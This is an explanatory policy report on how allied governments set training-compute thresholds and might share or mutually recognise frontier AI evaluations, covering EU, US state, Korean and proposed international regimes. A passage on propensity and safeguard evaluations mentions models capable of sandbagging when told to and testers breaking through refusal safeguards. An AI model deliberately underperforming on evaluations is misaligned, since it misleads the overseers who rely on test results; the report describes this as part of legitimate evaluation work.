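# Common compute thresholds and mutually recognised evaluations of frontier AI among allied governments

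## Compute thresholds, model evaluations and recognition explained

Common compute thresholds and mutually recognised evaluations are two proposed ways for allied governments to coordinate their oversight of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, above which a legal duty or a closer review applies. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Several allied governments now use thresholds, evaluations or both, but they chose them separately. Their triggers and tests differ, and no government has to accept another's findings. A developer may have to satisfy several governments about the same model, and a small testing body may spend weeks repeating a partner's work. But a government that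 accepts foreign findings depends on foreign testers for the safety of its own public.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is in practice one multiplication or one addition. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which runs at 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The thresholds discussed here refer to total operations.

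A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every training token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction. In this forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, hence two operations per parameter. The computer then works backward from the error in the prediction to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so four operations per parameter, and the whole cycle comes to six. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count, and *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) spells out the arithmetic behind it. Multiplying by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the usual estimate:

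training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example because the company published the numbers. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, but its engineers may well have used the same formula, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic. A more independent check, given in the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached in practice. Using the Commission's values for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at peak, with half of that reached), 10,000 chips would need about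 89 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Someone who knows how many chips a developer rented, and for how long, can therefore check the developer's figure without access to the model. Heim and Koessler count this among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure.

Both methods give estimates. The factor of six leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same stretch of text, which is usually a small part of the total in large models. It also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. But in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the parameters active for a given token. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. The Commission lets developers choose their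 method, provided they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent.

Two governments could also write the same threshold into law and still cover different models, because they may disagree about which compute to count. The Commission counts nearly everything that adds to a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data) and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute spent on testing the model or on experiments that only taught the engineers something. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it too often to keep re-measuring. That share dates from 2024 and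 has probably grown since.

### What a threshold does

A compute threshold selects models for further scrutiny by requiring the developer to notify a government, test the model, or both once training compute exceeds a set amount. Heim and Koessler call this an "initial filter". Compute suits that role largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas an evaluator needs a model to test. The estimate also costs little, and the threshold spares small firms that could never afford a training run of that size.

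A compute threshold does not measure danger, since some models trained with a great deal of compute pose little concern and some trained with much less could do serious harm. Heim and Koessler accept both points and would therefore have evaluation results, not the FLOP count, determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. The Llama model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order, although it is equally dangerous in both jurisdictions.

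### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can and cannot do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, checks whether models can find security flaws in computer code. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A poor score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out. Evaluators draw out abilities with prompting, tools and tuning, a process called elicitation, which can change results considerably. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best supporting software around a model raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent compared with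 the same generation of models with only basic support.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do with the abilities it has. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes an honesty test, which checks whether a model gives answers that contradict what it has learned. A knowledge test would miss this problem because the model knows the right answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that some models were capable of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) when told to, but that it had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that, among systems of similar ability, differences in traits such as risk aversion lead to predictable differences in how well they perform.

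Safeguard evaluations test the protections a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Expert testers try to get past the protections and record how much effort it takes. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK institute found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. Developers can change safeguards without training a new model, so the results can go out of date quickly.

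Current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability or behaviour, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges. A reassuring result means that the evaluators looked for a problem and did not find it. A government that accepts such a result from abroad is therefore trusting that the foreign evaluators searched thoroughly enough.

### Steps of cooperation

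Governments can cooperate on evaluations to very different degrees, and using the word "recognition" for several of them causes much confusion. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Step | What the governments do | What each one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Tell each other about risks, incidents and test findings | Sole control over what it knows |
| Joint tests | Test the same model together | Sole say over the design of the test, and some privacy about its own methods and mistakes |
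| Common methods | Agree on how to run tests and report them | Freedom to change its tests on its own |
| Recognition of results | Accept a partner's findings as valid evidence | The right to insist on a test of its own before it acts |
| Recognition of approvals | Accept a partner's permission to release a model | The decision itself |

Recent agreements between institutes belong in the upper rows. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier risks, good practice in evaluation and work on technical standards, and they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute signed a narrower agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, on evaluation practice and the sharing of research findings. Even these steps carry risks, because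 details of a dangerous-capability test could help someone reproduce the danger. An institute may also lack the power to bring a partner into a test at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

Recognition of results brings the largest change. Without it, a government can learn from a partner's finding and still set it aside. Once a government has agreed to accept the finding, an error by the partner's testers becomes its problem too. Recognition arrangements therefore tend to need peer assessment, in which members check that another member's testing body is competent. Each government still decides how to act on a finding. Two countries might accept, for example, that a model gives a beginner real help with a virus experiment, and one might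 allow its release with stronger safeguards while the other refuses it.

Recognition of approvals only makes sense where governments require release approval, meaning permission before a developer may deploy or sell a model. A government that recognised a partner's approvals would have to allow a model that its own officials might have rejected.

### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and reliance

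Harmonisation means that governments adopt the same rule or test. Mutual recognition means that they agree to accept each other's test results or approvals, whether or not their rules are the same. Reliance means that one government uses another's assessment in its own decision without being bound by it.

Suppose Britain and Japan both want to know whether a model can help an attacker break into a power company's network. If they agree on one test and each run it on the model, they have harmonised, but the model is still tested twice. If each keeps its own test but promises to accept the other's result, they have mutual recognition without harmonisation, and the developer needs only one test. If Japanese officials read the British report, find it persuasive and skip part of their own work, that is reliance, which Japan could start or stop at any time without a treaty.

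Harmonisation makes recognition easier because officials more readily trust a test they also use. But it does not produce recognition by itself, and governments may want to cooperate without harmonising. After a remote meeting of governments and AI companies in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

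### The allies and the Network

"Allied" has no fixed legal meaning in this debate. It usually refers to the United States and its close security partners: the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, and the European Union with its member states. The EU fits the term imperfectly because it regulates as one body, although a few of its members belong to no military alliance such as NATO. China is not normally included.

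These governments discuss evaluation in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It dates from November 2024, and *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, names the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as its founder. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the new name after a meeting in San Diego and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The same statement describes the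 aim as "internationally recognised approaches" to measurement. The phrase refers to methods that experts in many countries regard as sound, and the members have not promised to accept one another's results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the Network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, so the Network is at the step of common methods.

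Some people want one international standard and a common body that certifies models against it. Others want national institutes to accept each other's test results while each government keeps its own rules. A third group would leave control with each nation and keep shared standards voluntary. They disagree about whether training compute can serve as a common trigger, whether different institutes get the same result when they test the same model, how much secret information and legal authority a government can give its partners, and whether an agreement among allies is enough when other countries also build frontier models.

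## What allied governments require of frontier developers now

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have set training compute thresholds in law. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in South Korea, California and New York, and almost certainly 10^26 in Illinois. Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia have no statutory threshold. None of these governments requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the laws differ mainly in which developers must test and disclose, and in whether anyone outside the company checks the work.

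| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Compute counted | Main duties | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Nearly everything that adds to abilities before release, including private synthetic data | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
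| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26; further duties above $500 million in revenue | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; safety framework (large firms) | No compulsory outside check; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation, large firms only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million, large firms only |
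| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Independent auditors from 2028; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus further criteria | Cumulative training compute | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, send results to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
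| UK, Japan, Canada, Australia | None | None | None specific to frontier models | Institutes, where developers cooperate | None |

### The European Union

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties for its developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its abilities or its number of users.

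Article 55 sets out those duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most developers are expected to show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework setting out which risks it will tolerate, and gives the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or it has searched and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety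 chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers, and the power to fine, apply from August 2026. The EU regime is the only one in the table that lets a public authority demand access to a frontier model specifically to evaluate it.

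The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It left the figure unchanged when it published guidelines on counting compute in July 2025. Under those guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

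### California, New York and Illinois

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, and the results of their safety tests, to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force before 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Before or at release, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report covering basic matters such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency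 Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The stricter duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a firm must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a company may run a powerful model for months before selling it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must describe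 how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the law requires no particular test and no minimum level of outside scrutiny.

New York's law is now almost the same as California's. Its first version defined large developers by their spending on compute, more than $5 million on a single model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The threshold and the method of counting compute now match California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law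 doesn't cover companies that only build products on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

This harmonisation came about through copying, without any agreement between the two states, and reporting deadlines still differ. An incident that must be reported within 15 days in California must be reported within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will probably work to the shortest deadline.

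From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither California nor New York has this requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the $500 million revenue test and describes the law as largely tracking its predecessors, so the same 10^26 compute threshold probably applies. The penalties equal New York's, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

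An Illinois audit checks whether a developer complied with the statute and its own framework, rather than evaluating the model. The law firm Akerman compares the statute to securities regulation, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge the product. A developer could run every test in its framework and publish the summaries on time, and its model could still be dangerous because the framework was weak. A partner government would learn little from a clean audit about whether the model helps with a cyberattack.

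### The federal bill

Congress has passed no law that sets a compute threshold for frontier models or overrides the state ones. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 and counts later training as California does. Above that it has two tiers, which depend on spending as well as revenue over the previous three years:

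- A large frontier developer has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

A start-up with $60 million in sales and a billion-dollar training budget would count as a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's rules. The bill would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. That judgement is harder than the one an Illinois auditor makes, and licensing would let the federal government control who may make it.

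The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable on a new finding. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers would still not need permission to release a model.

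As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. But in November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the new version probably has the better chance of passing.

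An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of these attempts has become a statute, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The White House has had more effect by lobbying. A Utah bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million tests passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

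The United States is an awkward counterpart for allied governments because its binding rules are state laws, enforced by state attorneys general, while the federal institute that belongs to the Network tests models under voluntary agreements.

### South Korea and the allies without a threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won only if it ignores a corrective order, and has promised not to impose fines for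 at least the first year. That sum is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so what force the law has lies in the ministry's power to issue the order.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute threshold or penalties and relies on companies to cooperate with the government. Canada's general AI bill, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems without a compute threshold, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Australia consulted on mandatory guardrails in 2024 and later chose to rely mainly on existing law. Britain has a well-staffed AI institute but no frontier AI statute to back it. Three of these four governments also belong to the group most active in joint testing, so the countries with the most to offer in evaluation often have no legal duties to attach to the results.

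### Three models under every regime

Suppose three developers each offer a new model in all these places. Firm A has billions in revenue and trained its model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm B earned $40 million last year, has spent $600 million on AI in three years, and used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Firm C used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to distil its model, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as already in effect, with an assumed Illinois threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

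| Regime | A: 4 × 10^25, large firm | B: 2 × 10^26, small firm | C: 8 × 10^24, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties | Basic duties for general-purpose models, unless synthetic data takes it over 10^25 |
| California | None for this model | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no civil penalty | None |
| New York | None for this model | As in California, with 72 hours for incidents | None |
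| Illinois | None for this model | Transparency and incident reports, no audit | None |
| South Korea | No frontier safety duties | Safety duties, if the further criteria are met | No frontier safety duties |
| UK, Japan, Canada, Australia | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted as introduced | None for this model | Lowest tier: transparency and incident reports | None, unless an emergency order reaches it |

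Because the thresholds differ tenfold, Model A's developer must evaluate it for the EU but may have no legal duty to test it anywhere else. European officials may therefore have no findings from an American regulator to compare with their own.

With model B, the difference is the size of the firm. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so a firm with $40 million in revenue must undergo the same kind of evaluation as Google, although the Code allows small companies some simplification. The ceiling on its fines would be €15 million, because that is higher than three per cent of its revenue, which is $1.2 million. In California the firm must publish a short report and disclose incidents, but SB 53's section on civil penalties covers only large developers. Its employees have separate whistleblower rights and can sue over retaliation. SB 53's opening findings refer to not burdening smaller companies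 "behind the frontier", but that description hardly fits this firm, whose model used the most training compute of the three.

Model C is the hardest to place. At first sight it falls below every threshold. But the Commission counts the compute spent on generating private training data, and C is only 2 × 10^24 short of the European line. At two operations per parameter for each token, a larger model the size of Llama (405 billion parameters) would use up the difference after writing about 2.5 trillion tokens:

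2 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 tokens

If Firm C kept only a tenth of what the larger model wrote, it would cross the EU threshold with about 250 billion tokens of finished training data, because the compute used to generate the rejected text also counts. California's definition refers to the original training run and to changes made to a preceding model, but not to the compute that produced the data. Model C could therefore exceed the EU threshold while remaining below a tenth of California's.

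Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the first version of the law covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in compute. On the Commission's figures for an H100 chip, C's 8 × 10^24 operations would take about 4.5 million chip-hours, or $9 million at an assumed two dollars an hour. The first version would therefore have covered C if the larger model was itself a frontier model. New York dropped that test when it adopted California's definition. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in emergencies. An order suspending a model would extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it probably wouldn't apply to a rival that had copied the model independently.

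### Clauses that already recognise other rules

None of these regimes issues an approval that another state could recognise, but two American states and the EU have narrower clauses.

California law allows developers to follow a designated federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if it does not require reports to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. If the developer then breaks that standard, it violates state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

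Illinois goes further than California. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its agency must designate equivalent federal requirements, while California's agency may choose whether to, and the Illinois clause covers risk mitigation and independent audits as well as incidents. Both states' clauses apply only to federal rules, so neither state could accept an EU or Korean rule without new legislation. The clauses also recognise requirements, which is easier than recognising test results, because California officials need only compare two texts and don't have to judge whether someone else's testers were competent. Keith (2026) reported in December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so for now the clauses have little to apply to.

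SB 53 also allows for outside rules to influence its definition of a frontier model. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It has to consider thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. The legislature would still have to vote on any change. In the EU, the Commission can change its threshold itself, while under the FRONTIER Act federal officials could raise theirs but not lower it. So even if the allies agreed on one threshold, they would have no common way of keeping it the same.

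Article 39 of the AI Act is the only one of these clauses that applies across national borders. It allows a testing body in a non-EU country to do the work of a European "notified body", an organisation that checks products against EU law before sale. The EU must first conclude an agreement with the country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. A British body working under Article 39 would certify compliance with the AI Act, not with British rules. Notified bodies deal with high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric tools and AI in regulated products. They have no role in the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly. The Commission can still choose to give weight to a UK AISI report on a frontier model, but that would be reliance, which doesn't depend on Article 39.

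## The case for one international standard and a common certifying body

National rules for frontier AI apply only within a country's borders, but people there can use models released elsewhere. If ten governments require testing and an eleventh requires none, a developer in the eleventh country can release an untested model that people in all eleven can use online the same day. The ten governments have then imposed costs on their own developers without making their own public much safer. Supporters of a single international standard conclude that everyone's risk depends on the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. The clauses in California and Illinois that accept equivalent federal rules can't solve this problem, because they only work between governments that already regulate.

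Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A trained model is essentially a digital file, so a thief can copy it exactly and carry it abroad on an ordinary storage device. Someone could also use a model to design a chemical or biological agent in one country and release the agent in another. Trager and colleagues also expect competition to weaken national rules. A government may loosen regulation to help its AI industry, and its neighbours may respond by doing the same, creating a "race to the bottom".

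The claim that developers will relocate is the weaker part of this argument. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever its offices are, so a firm that moves must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 took effect, although that law is recent and imposes few requirements. But a rule tied to sales gives little protection against a stolen model, or against one that a developer with no European business gives away online.

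Trager and colleagues think many developers would welcome a common standard. One set of rules costs less to follow than a dozen, and a firm under strict regulation wants its competitors to be regulated as strictly. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power.

### Certifying countries rather than companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole countries. The scheme has five steps:

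1. Participating governments agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to license and inspect.
3. The IAIO audits each country, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban the import or sale of AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified country.
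5. Certified countries can also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

The idea comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Maritime Organization, for example, audits countries rather than ships. It has no power to punish countries that fail, but other countries' ports can detain or turn away their ships, so governments take the audits seriously. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, also rates countries on 11 practical outcomes. If the IAIO did the same, a government couldn't pass by enacting a good law while leaving its regulator without staff.

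Auditing countries rather than companies also protects commercial secrets, because national regulators would inspect their own developers and the international auditors would inspect the regulators. Governments with leading developers might otherwise fear that rivals would use inspections to copy their technology, as scholars believe some states did through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

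Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard with three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. Firms that train large models would need the second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. All three models compared in the previous section, including the distilled one, would need a licence.

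Suppose a country with cheap electricity and no AI law attracts a developer, and the IAIO refuses to certify the country. Companies in Germany can then no longer buy software built on the developer's models, and chipmakers in certified countries can't supply its data centre. The developer would probably lose more in sales than it saved by moving. The country could regain access by passing the necessary law. If it was too small to run a regulator, it could ask the IAIO to monitor the developer.

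The certified countries still have to enforce the bans, and each may prefer to leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest an optional stronger version, in which a country must write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. They accept that this requirement makes the arrangement harder to start. The arrangement could also unravel if a few large markets left.

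Enforcing an import ban on AI would be harder than turning away a ship. A customer can reach a model through an ordinary internet connection, and a finished product may contain unlabelled code written by an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control rules would have to develop further.

The IAIO also needs a standard to certify against, and governments haven't agreed on one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it compares nearly all address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. An auditor would struggle even to establish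 that two of these countries regulate the same models.

Trager and colleagues reply that the standard need only be a minimum. Governments can disagree about privacy, as the EU and the United States do, and still agree on risks to public safety. Each can choose its own way of meeting the standard, and certification would begin only once there was enough consensus. Auditing a regulator is also easier than certifying a model. An auditor can check whether a national institute has the legal power to demand access to a model, even if there is no agreed test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

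But most of the allies would fail such an audit today, because they have no national frontier AI statute. The first version of the standard would have to exclude them or require very little.

### An international agency for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national law. He describes how governments could tighten four kinds of duty for models above a compute threshold as the risks grow:

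- **Training:** A developer at first only notifies the government of a planned training run. Later it must submit a risk assessment, and eventually it needs permission to start.
- **Security:** Developers must meet stricter standards against theft. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of five security levels set out by RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs but not a capable state.
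- **Data centres:** Auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest centres use their chips, and may inspect them. One method is to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that nobody has declared.
- **Release:** Independent bodies test the finished model, and a regulator decides whether the developer may deploy it. If the results are not good enough, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

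The last of these is release approval, which Belfield calls a "release gate".

An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national regimes and monitor whether countries kept to common safeguards. Its model is the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which gives countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of national institutes. The institutes would first run evaluations and cooperate more closely, and governments would develop the safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial audits and inspections of data centres.

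To make countries comply, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Chips suit this purpose better than software because officials can count them and very few companies can make them. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

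Since American companies design most of these chips, the agreement would need the US government's support. The case for it also depends on Belfield's assumption that progress will keep requiring more and more compute. He says the case would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. The agency would also have no release rules to harmonise until its members had passed some. Belfield expects the work to take years or decades.

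### Treaties with compute limits

Other proposals would put a compute threshold into a treaty. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the proposals published since 2023 and find that their thresholds are generally lower than those in law. The table compares both sets of thresholds with the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Belfield puts that compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

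| Threshold (FLOP) | Who proposes or uses it | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | One 20,000th |
| 10^23 | Bilge | One 200th |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | One 20th |
| 10^25 | PauseAI, a campaign group; the EU | Half |
| 10^26 | South Korea, California, New York | Five times |

The treaty thresholds are probably lower because several of the treaty authors want to prevent a catastrophe, while legislators wanted to cover only a handful of large companies. For these treaty authors, missing one dangerous model is far worse than regulating many harmless ones. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a low threshold leaves some margin. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the proposal's thresholds.

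A low threshold brings in many more developers. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip and the two dollars an hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take:

10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 562,000 chip-hours

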